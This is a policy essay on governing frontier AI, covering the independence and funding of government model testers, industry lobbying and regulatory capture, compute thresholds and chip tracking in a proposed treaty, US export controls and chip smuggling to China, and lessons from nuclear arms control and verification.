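The June executive order has a similar weakness, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on either judgement. The federation suggests giving the assessment to federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not rely on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

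AISI is not formally independent either. It is part of a ministry, has no regulatory power and keeps much of its research private. It needs the companies' cooperation to see models before release, which could make it reluctant to offend them. Still, it gives the British public some information that the companies did not write. It published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and its Zero Energy results two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

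### Congress cannot agree where the job belongs

A statute could protect the centre's budget and leadership, but members of Congress disagree about which department should handle AI safety. Trahan favours the Commerce Department, where she says the work is visible to the public "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Lieu and Moran's kill-switch bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Roll Call also reported that the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, Ted Cruz, was working on a bill, while its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, was outside the negotiations and opposed light-touch regulation.

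These disputes are partly about jurisdiction, since moving a programme to another department tends to change which committee oversees it. The choice also affects how the tester would behave. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with stopping a profitable product. Energy has experience with nuclear secrets and powerful computers, though it might publish less. According to Transformer, some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving the centre to Energy, State or the Pentagon.

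The centre's funding has been just as hard to settle. FedScoop reported that Jay Obernolte proposed raising it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know what the centre would need. The senior Democrat on the committee said she would have supported the amendment. A House rule also stopped the committee from exceeding $20 million, less than even IFP's minimal version would cost.

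### Industry money and the charge of capture

The companies that a regulator would oversee, along with their executives and investors, also spend money to influence the election of the politicians who would decide its powers. In August 2025, a political fund called Leading the Future announced more than $100 million in funding for the 2026 midterm elections. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund opposed strict state laws on AI, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

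Those were only early commitments to the campaign, but Anthropic's single gift was larger than the American testing centre's annual funding, and Leading the Future's opening sum was nearly seven times that funding.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Capture can happen without bribery when officials depend on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or hear from them more often than from anyone else.

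AI regulation is unusually exposed to industry influence. Several of AISI's leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because few other people have the experience. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, which removed one conflict of interest at considerable cost to himself. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Under OpenAI's plan, the American centre would develop its testing methods together with the companies it tests. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it". Public consultation on each change would reduce that influence but would also slow the changes.

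Axios reported in December that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The charge is broadly plausible. Anthropic is already at the frontier. The plan exempts small companies, but one that grew would have to pay for tests and audits just as it became a serious competitor. Khan calls such requirements a "tollbooth" for start-ups.

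Amodei's concessions on lawsuits and state laws are part of the reply. Opponents of regulation also have interests. AI investors save money if Congress does nothing, so if a financial motive discredits Amodei's argument, it discredits theirs too. A rule can also benefit both its sponsor and the public. Strict inspections, for example, benefit both passengers and airlines with good safety records.

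In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. In support of his charge, Sacks has so far identified only a possible motive, and there is no policy yet to examine.

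A company's lobbying could provide some evidence of its motives before a law passes. A company acting mainly in the public interest should support provisions that hurt it, such as a well-funded tester with power over its internal research, and keep supporting them when they are about to apply to its own model. It should also accept thresholds that outsiders set. If Anthropic backed strict rules in public while its lobbyists worked to weaken the parts that would slow its next model, Sacks would have a much stronger case.

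After a law passes, the best evidence on whether the regulator has been captured would be how it treats similar models. If two models got the same test results, but the regulator cleared the market leader's in two weeks and held a newcomer's for six months, that would point to capture. If it held both for six months, the charge of capture would look weak. Outsiders can make that comparison only if the regulator publishes its test results and decisions, which the American centre has not done since June.

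## How long computing power can serve as a lever

Officials can count the chips used to train a model even though they cannot yet reliably judge what the model will do. AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023) explained that governments concentrate on computing power because data and algorithms are information and so almost impossible to control. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, install and power, and only a few companies can make the best ones. They are the closest thing in AI to the enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and governance, told CyberScoop that controlling hardware was an imperfect form of governance but "the best one we have available".

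Chips are a useful lever only as long as dangerous models need a lot of them and governments can find out where they are.

### From lithography machine to data centre

Production of an advanced chip begins with a machine that prints tiny circuits on silicon using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of these machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows that the next stages are almost as concentrated, and collects the measures that treaty proposals would apply along the supply chain.

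| Stage | Who dominates it | What a state could do |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Refuse export licences |
| Advanced processors and their packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Inspect factories, and track or cap output |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Monitor production |
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | License exports and register each chip's location |
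| Data centres | Cloud and AI companies in many countries | Inspect sites and check customers' identities |

A few governments could control the stages of the chip supply chain that come before the data centre. When the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, it sought the support of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

Chips that companies have already sold are much harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to particular companies and attributed another 1.1 million to China. Some of the other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, have no known owner. Governments could trace more chips than outside researchers can, because they can demand sales records.

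Koopmanschap and Barten asked which parts of a control system would fail first if dangerous models came to need fewer chips. They think the search for hidden chips would fail first, because a small facility looks much like any other building and there are far more buildings to check. Inspectors, they think, could still watch the chips in monitored facilities and track new chips from the factory. They considered only technical feasibility, not whether governments would let inspectors in.

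### A treaty that counts chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards superintelligence, has drafted a treaty on this basis. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict AI training, potentially for decades.

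The main rule relies on compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations triggers duties to publish and report. The thresholds in the draft treaty are far lower and have harsher consequences:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
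| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Developers have already passed the upper limit many times. Training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and anyone can download either model. The treaty would allow people to keep using such models but not to train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and they think guessing too high could be disastrous.

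To enforce the limit, the coalition would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. If each H100 performs a million billion operations a second, 16 of them would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. With today's methods, a group of chips small enough to avoid monitoring would therefore be too slow to be much use for prohibited training.

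Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, data on electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, but tamper-resistant mechanisms built into them might later replace some inspections.

A limit on compute alone would leave researchers free to invent methods that need less of it. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or undermine verification, but exempts work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews and whistleblower programmes.

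In November 2025, they believed the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but the political will did not exist. They suggested starting with transparency measures and building up. They acknowledged that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. But they thought that if the United States paused alone, it would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

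### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed falls *r*-fold each year, a *G*-fold gap in compute closes in log *G* ÷ log *r* years.

Suppose a dangerous model now takes 10²⁶ operations to train, 100 times what the draft treaty permits. If the number of operations needed falls 3-fold a year, it would reach the treaty's limit in log 100 ÷ log 3, or about 4.2 years. A developer could then train the model without breaking the limit, although inspectors would still monitor the training. After another 4.2 years, the training run would be small enough to need no monitoring.

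| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until a permitted run is enough | Years until an unmonitored run is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Researchers disagree widely about the real rate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly 3- or 4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2- and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16- to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. The data are poor because companies often keep their training compute secret, and models master most benchmarks too quickly for anyone to measure a long trend.

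The fastest estimates probably exaggerate how soon a small project could build something new. MIRI measured how little compute developers need to match a capability that somebody else has already reached, often by distillation, which means training a model to imitate an existing "teacher" model. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. If nobody has built a dangerous model yet, a small project has no teacher from which to distill one.

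Some improvements also work much better in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a tiny experiment, and 26 times less in an experiment 30 times as large. A treaty that stopped training runs from growing would therefore block some efficiency gains too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that restricting research on algorithms without restricting compute would probably not work.

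But progress can also come in jumps, with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs about 7-fold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Even at the slow rate of 3-fold a year, the compute needed falls about 59,000-fold in a decade, so a limit on chips could not by itself sustain a halt lasting decades. The halt would have to depend mainly on the research ban, which would become harder to enforce as AI took over more of the research, because inspectors can interview a few thousand people but not every copy of a model.

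A legislature can lower a threshold as methods improve, but each reduction brings in more organisations and makes enforcement more expensive. The harm from an outdated threshold depends on the law. If California's goes out of date, some developers escape a reporting duty until the legislature updates the threshold, whereas an outdated threshold in the treaty could let a single developer legally build what the treaty exists to prevent.

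### Running a model takes far fewer chips

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, a co-author of the draft treaty, not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) Much of his argument rests on the difference between how many chips it takes to train a model and how many it takes to run one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single group of a few chips can run the finished model.

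Suppose eight chips are enough to run one copy of a model. A company that trained the model on 10,000 chips could then run 1,250 copies on the same hardware. Anyone who obtained the weights could run a copy on eight chips, half the number the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Governments would have to monitor very small groups of chips to contain the model, so Barnett wants them to act before anyone trains it.

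Nobody knows how to prove to other countries that every copy of a dangerous model has been deleted. Training produces many copies on different chips, and the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

A threshold for training compute also does not account for what a model gains by computing for longer when it answers, so a model below the threshold might still become dangerous in use. But the extra computation requires hardware. If a task takes 1,000 times as much compute as usual, a data centre that could have run 1,000 copies of the model can run only one. Barnett notes that the most demanding uses may therefore be practical only in large data centres, which inspectors would already be monitoring. That protection will weaken as computing gets cheaper.

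Barnett sorts the ways that governments could lose control into four groups and judges whether they could recover from each:

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | – |
| Training thresholds | – | Developers learn to train across many small sites; research limits fail | Algorithms improve; new methods need less training compute |
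| Dangerous models | – | – | Someone builds one, releases one, or releases one that can spread by itself |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; threats against cheats are not credible | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts among countries | – |

Most of the political obstacles can be reversed, unlike most of the technical changes. A government that refuses inspections this year can accept them next year, but nobody can withdraw a published model or make researchers forget an efficient algorithm. Governments that wait for political will therefore lose options, even if the will eventually comes. Barnett adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so a government might pass one without noticing.

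He recommends that governments prepare now. They could locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, and demand information from developers about what their models can do. These steps would cost far less than a halt and would help a government that wanted any limit on training, including a temporary one. They would be less useful to a government that relied mainly on liability.

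### A pause while chips keep accumulating

A pause could become unstable even if both sides kept to it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both countries stop making their AI more capable but keep acquiring chips.

If the follower started cheating on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because it learns much of what it knows from the leader, and has less to learn as the gap closes. If it started two years in, its larger stock of chips would let it catch up in 5.7 months. The gap between the two countries' models would be the same, but the leader would have less than half as long to discover the cheating and respond.

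The inspectors would therefore have to get better. In Gan's example, cheating stops being worthwhile if the inspectors have about a 32% chance of discovering it before the follower catches up. That takes roughly a 3% chance of discovery each month at the start of the pause, and more than 6% after two years. But better inspection costs more, and the two countries gain only enough from the agreement to pay for a chance of a little over 5% a month. The required chance reaches that limit after about 19 months.

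Halving the cost of inspection would keep the agreement going for almost 32 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the first day, and the agreement could not start even at the original inspection cost. Gan also considers a treaty that commits both countries to equal safety research, which would make cooperation more valuable to each and extend the agreement to about 25 months.

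Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The more reliable finding is that a treaty becomes harder to police if it limits how countries use chips but lets their stocks grow. A limit on chip production would slow that growth. Koopmanschap and Barten found such a limit in only two of the eight proposals they reviewed, one of which was the MIRI draft.

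### The American attempt to keep chips from China

US export controls on China are the best practical test of chips as a lever, and the policy has changed repeatedly. In 2022 the Biden administration banned sales of the most advanced chips to China. It later wrote a broader rule on their global spread, which the Trump administration cancelled. Nvidia also had to write off its stock of the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for China, as its chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure*.

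Trump then said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, an advanced chip, if the United States received 25% of the profits, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses warn Congress against AI chip sales to China*. The government later approved licences for selected Chinese clients, but Nvidia's forecast included no revenue from China, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. Such reversals weaken the policy because the bans encourage China to develop its own chips, and the exceptions let it buy American ones in the meantime.

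Some chips also reached China without permission. In a closed interview with two House committees on 1 December 2026, Huang first said that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had not diverted Nvidia's chips to China. By the end, he had accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone there, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports that the top House Republican also said Huang had "recanted". The interview did not establish the scale of the problem. According to the Republicans' summary, Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed.

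The government may have been slow to use the powers it had. Nvidia says it never received a formal warning about Megaspeed and voluntarily stopped selling to the company in June 2025, a month after federal investigators asked for its sales records. Meeks wants to know why the administration gave no warning and adopted no new rules against smuggling. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026) mentions bills that would restrict Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and require chip tracking.

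Chinese developers can sometimes use chips located outside China. At a Senate hearing two days later, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that they were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott called this unacceptable, but it may often be legal, since the export rules generally don't cover cloud computing.

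Barnett recommends selling small customers remote access to chips rather than the chips themselves, since that keeps the hardware in a few large data centres that governments can find. Remote access makes it easier to know what everyone is doing with computing power, but it is a loophole in efforts to deny that power to China. A country may have to choose between these aims, and the choice affects how useful chips would be for a later treaty.

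The smuggling is a bad sign for that treaty. Hundreds of thousands of untraced chips would be enough for several frontier training projects if someone could gather them, and the United States has struggled to track sales by its own largest chip company. But today's controls have to work against China's wishes. Under a treaty, China would help count the chips if its leaders wanted the treaty to succeed.

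### Two readings of a short lag

Scher and colleagues put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones in late 2025, and the AI Futures Project assumes a lag of four to eight months in its scenarios. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag is also a rough estimate of how long it takes before anyone can download a model close to the current frontier.

Supporters of the controls credit them with keeping China behind. In testimony published by the think tank FDD (2026), Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, called China's shortage of advanced chips the "central bottleneck" that stops it from overtaking the United States. Pottinger (2026) also argued that Chinese leaders were far less confident than Huang about China's position, and were struggling with an American advantage that was still growing. Consistent with this account,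 Epoch AI attributed only about 6% of the world's frontier chips to China.

Huang, who would profit from selling to China, calls the controls a failure. On this view, years of restrictions have achieved little if China lags by only a few months, and the scarcity of chips has led Chinese developers to become more efficient. The final training run for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million, on more powerful chips. However, Epoch AI also found that DeepSeek's most important innovations worked best at scale, so DeepSeek would probably have achieved more with more chips.

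The lag alone cannot settle the argument, because a follower can stay close by learning from the leader. In Gan's scenario, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leading country. At the same level of capability, the follower's own research would move at only 13% of the leader's pace. These figures follow from Gan's assumptions about the lag and the time needed to catch up, so they do not measure China's actual dependence. But they show how a country could be only six months behind despite a severe shortage of chips.

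If that is roughly what is happening, the controls do more to slow China's independent progress and limit how many copies of a model it can run than to delay its matching an American model. That is valuable to a government that wants room to pause its own AI development. It is much less useful to a government trying to keep a dangerous capability scarce, a kind of policy that Narayanan and Kapoor consider brittle. If a follower matches that capability and publishes the weights, it could become available to everyone within months.

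## What nuclear arms control achieved, and by what means

The idea of controlling a technology through its scarcest physical ingredient comes from nuclear arms control, as do most proposals for an international AI agency. Nuclear weapons spread much less than experts in the 1960s expected, and treaties were only one of the reasons.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, set out the terms in a speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives.

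Baruch took most of the design from a State Department report that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had helped to write. Oppenheimer and his colleagues did not think inspection was enough if countries could run their own plants for making bomb material, because inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for. They wanted only the authority to run such plants, so that any national plant would itself be a violation, which Baruch called "an unambiguous danger signal".

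Baruch estimated that a country might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the authority's plants. He therefore wanted fast punishment, with no veto for the great powers. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. They would keep the veto and punish violators under their own laws.

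Each plan asked the other side to give up its advantage first. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the Baruch Plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, after which the United States could have withdrawn, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, made the same objection in 1946. The plan asked the Soviet Union to reveal its scientific progress and its uranium and thorium supplies, and Wallace said that American ignorance of these two things was all the Soviet Union had to bargain with.

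The commission endorsed Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

Better diplomacy probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. In 1949 US intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

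Baruch's quarrel over the veto mattered little, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was the threat of war, and no voting rule could change that. The United States and the Soviet Union had fewer than 20 atomic bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear warheads by 1959.

### A bargain between unequal parties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was much less ambitious. Countries that had already tested a nuclear weapon could keep their arsenals, but they promised not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from countries that already had it. The treaty came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh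 NPT Review Conference* (2026).

The bargain is lopsided because inspectors check the promise not to build weapons, while the promise to disarm has no deadline. Members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. A dispute between the United States and Iran then helped prevent agreement on the remaining text, though the treaty is still in force.

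The treaty was also weak at first. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, compared the early treaty in the magazine Asterisk to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". France and China did not join until 1992, and several countries with active weapons programmes also stayed out. Even a member that follows the rules may enrich uranium for power stations, which takes the country much of the way to a bomb.

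### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to verify that members are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. These checks start from what a government declares. According to Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors count fuel rods and containers, measure their contents, and compare the results with the operator's records and the government's declaration. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits. Inspectors also take environmental samples, which can contain traces of undeclared activity.

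The accounting resembles a stock check. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 50 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find only 87 kg, they have to work out whether the 3 kg difference comes from measurement error, waste stuck in the pipes or theft.

How serious it is for material to go missing depends on how much a bomb needs. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. For uranium below 20%, which needs more enrichment first, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

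These amounts determine how often inspectors visit, since the aim is to prevent anyone from diverting a significant quantity between inspections. A bomb could need less. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Energy Department uses 4 kg for plutonium. Adopting that figure would require the agency, which is already short of money, to inspect about twice as often. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the quantities about eightfold, to roughly 1 kg for plutonium.

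Large plants are difficult to monitor even with the present figures. If a plant processes 800 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, the error could be 8 kg, which is one significant quantity.

The worse problem is material that a government never declares. Inspectors discovered in the 1990s that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but only in countries that accept it. Of the 182 countries with comprehensive safeguards in 2024, 137 had accepted the protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the declared material.

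### What Washington and Moscow counted

The superpowers limited their own arsenals through a separate series of treaties.

| Treaty | Signed | What it limited | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Its own intelligence |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | Missile defences | Its own intelligence |
| SALT II (never ratified) | 1979 | Launchers and bombers | Its own intelligence |
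| INF Treaty | 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspections |
| START I | 1991 | Missiles, bombers and the warheads assigned to them | Inspections and data exchanges |
| New START | 2010 | Deployed warheads, missiles and bombers | Inspections and data exchanges |

The early treaties counted launchers because satellites could see missile silos but not how many warheads were inside each missile. But the United States and the Soviet Union both fitted several warheads to each one. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, concedes that the SALT treaties did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals, though it credits them with preparing the way for treaties that did. According to Robichaud, the two countries still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended.

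New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). Counting the warheads required each country to let in the other's inspectors, who could choose a missile and have the host open it. The host could cover the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without learning how they were made.

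### After New START

Verification under the treaty stopped well before its limits expired. Inspections ended during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026). Thomas Wright, a former US official quoted by RFE/RL, called what remained a "zombie extension".

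New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that, for the first time since 1972, no treaty caps U.S. and Russian strategic weapons. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year, but the United States never formally replied. Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did.

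Such restraint is fragile, but it does not depend on a treaty being in force. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre find that the legal status of an arms agreement has made little difference to its success. Countries comply mostly because they fear that their rivals would respond in kind. Without inspections, though, each side has to rely on its own intelligence to know whether the other has added warheads.

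Donald Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. On 19 November 2026 he met Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In one small sign of movement, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

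### Kennedy's forecast and the count today

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Four countries had them at the time, and nine have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

The secret study behind the warning was more accurate than the warning. According to Robichaud, it named eight countries that might get the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Half of them eventually built one, although India and South Africa took longer than predicted and South Africa later dismantled its six weapons. The study wrongly predicted that a much larger group would follow as bombs became cheaper.

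Kennedy's figure is a poor measure of what policy achieved, because nobody knows what would have happened without the policy. Forecasters tended to assume that a country would build the bomb once it could. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation to do so. Many later did, so some of the gap between 25 and nine is due to a wrong assumption about what governments wanted.

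The fall in warhead numbers is easier to measure. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, estimates that the nine nuclear-armed countries had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. That is about a fifth of what the two superpowers alone had at the end of the Cold War. SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years. Most of the decline so far came from dismantling retired warheads, and Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that the number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025.

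### Treaties, alliances, cost and force

Robichaud thinks most governments weighed the pros and cons and decided that they did not want the bomb. That makes it hard to tell how much the NPT achieved. Governments that didn't want nuclear weapons gave up nothing by signing, and many of those that wanted them didn't sign. The high rate of compliance among members may therefore mainly reflect which governments chose to join.

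Alliances probably mattered a lot. The United States promised to defend allies that gave up nuclear ambitions, and the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions among its own allies. West Germany and Japan, both on the 1963 list, were under American protection and never built a bomb. India, Israel and South Africa, which had no comparable guarantee, each built one. But protection did not always prevent this, since Britain and France were members of NATO when they tested their first weapons.

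Raising the cost of a bomb deterred less committed governments more than determined ones. After India's test in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear equipment agreed on which items needed safeguards and began to coordinate their controls. These controls made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, but Pakistan and North Korea still built one. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who led Pakistan in the 1970s, had said his people would "eat grass or leaves" if they had to in order to get one.

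Force has also had mixed results. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Syria has no bomb. But Iraq still had a covert programme ten years after the raid. UN inspectors destroyed it after Iraq lost a war.

The NPT's main contribution may have been to help these other methods work. An ally is more likely to rely on a promise of protection if inspectors are checking its neighbours. Sanctions are easier to organise against a country that has broken a rule it accepted. And in regions such as Latin America, where all 33 countries joined a treaty banning nuclear weapons from the region, governments could reassure one another before a local arms race began. Because the methods worked together, nobody can measure the NPT's separate effect precisely.

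A better test may come if US allies start to doubt American guarantees. SIPRI reports that several European countries, including Germany, want to supplement American nuclear protection with arrangements involving France and Britain. If allies who doubted the guarantees still built no bombs of their own, that would be good evidence that the treaty and the norm against proliferation work without the alliances.

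### Why arms control is rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains why rivals seldom agree to stop an arms race even when it makes both sides poorer and less safe. To trust an agreement, each side has to see enough of the other's forces to know that it is not cheating. But what it sees "might also reveal vulnerabilities" (quoted in Lamberth and Scharre) that the observing side could exploit in a war or a renewed arms race.

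In the game of two racing countries, each got 3 if both held back and 2 if both raced. The penalty *p* deterred cheating only if *p* times the chance of discovery, *d*, was more than 1. Suppose being inspected also reduces a country's gain by *cd*, because better inspection exposes more. Keeping the agreement is then worth 3 − *cd*, which is better than racing only if *cd* is less than 1.

The chance of discovery therefore has to be higher than 1/*p* but lower than 1/*c*. If *p* is 2 and *c* is 1, any chance between 50% and 100% will do. If *p* stays at 2 but *c* rises to 3, inspectors need more than a 50% chance of catching a cheat, but neither country can tolerate more than 33%, so no amount of inspection works, even though both countries would prefer that both held back.

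Zaidi and Dafoe apply the argument to 1946. The Soviet bomb caught most American planners by surprise, so the United States would have needed very wide access to the Soviet Union to be sure it had no bomb. Stalin regarded that kind of access as a mortal danger. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have satisfied both sides.

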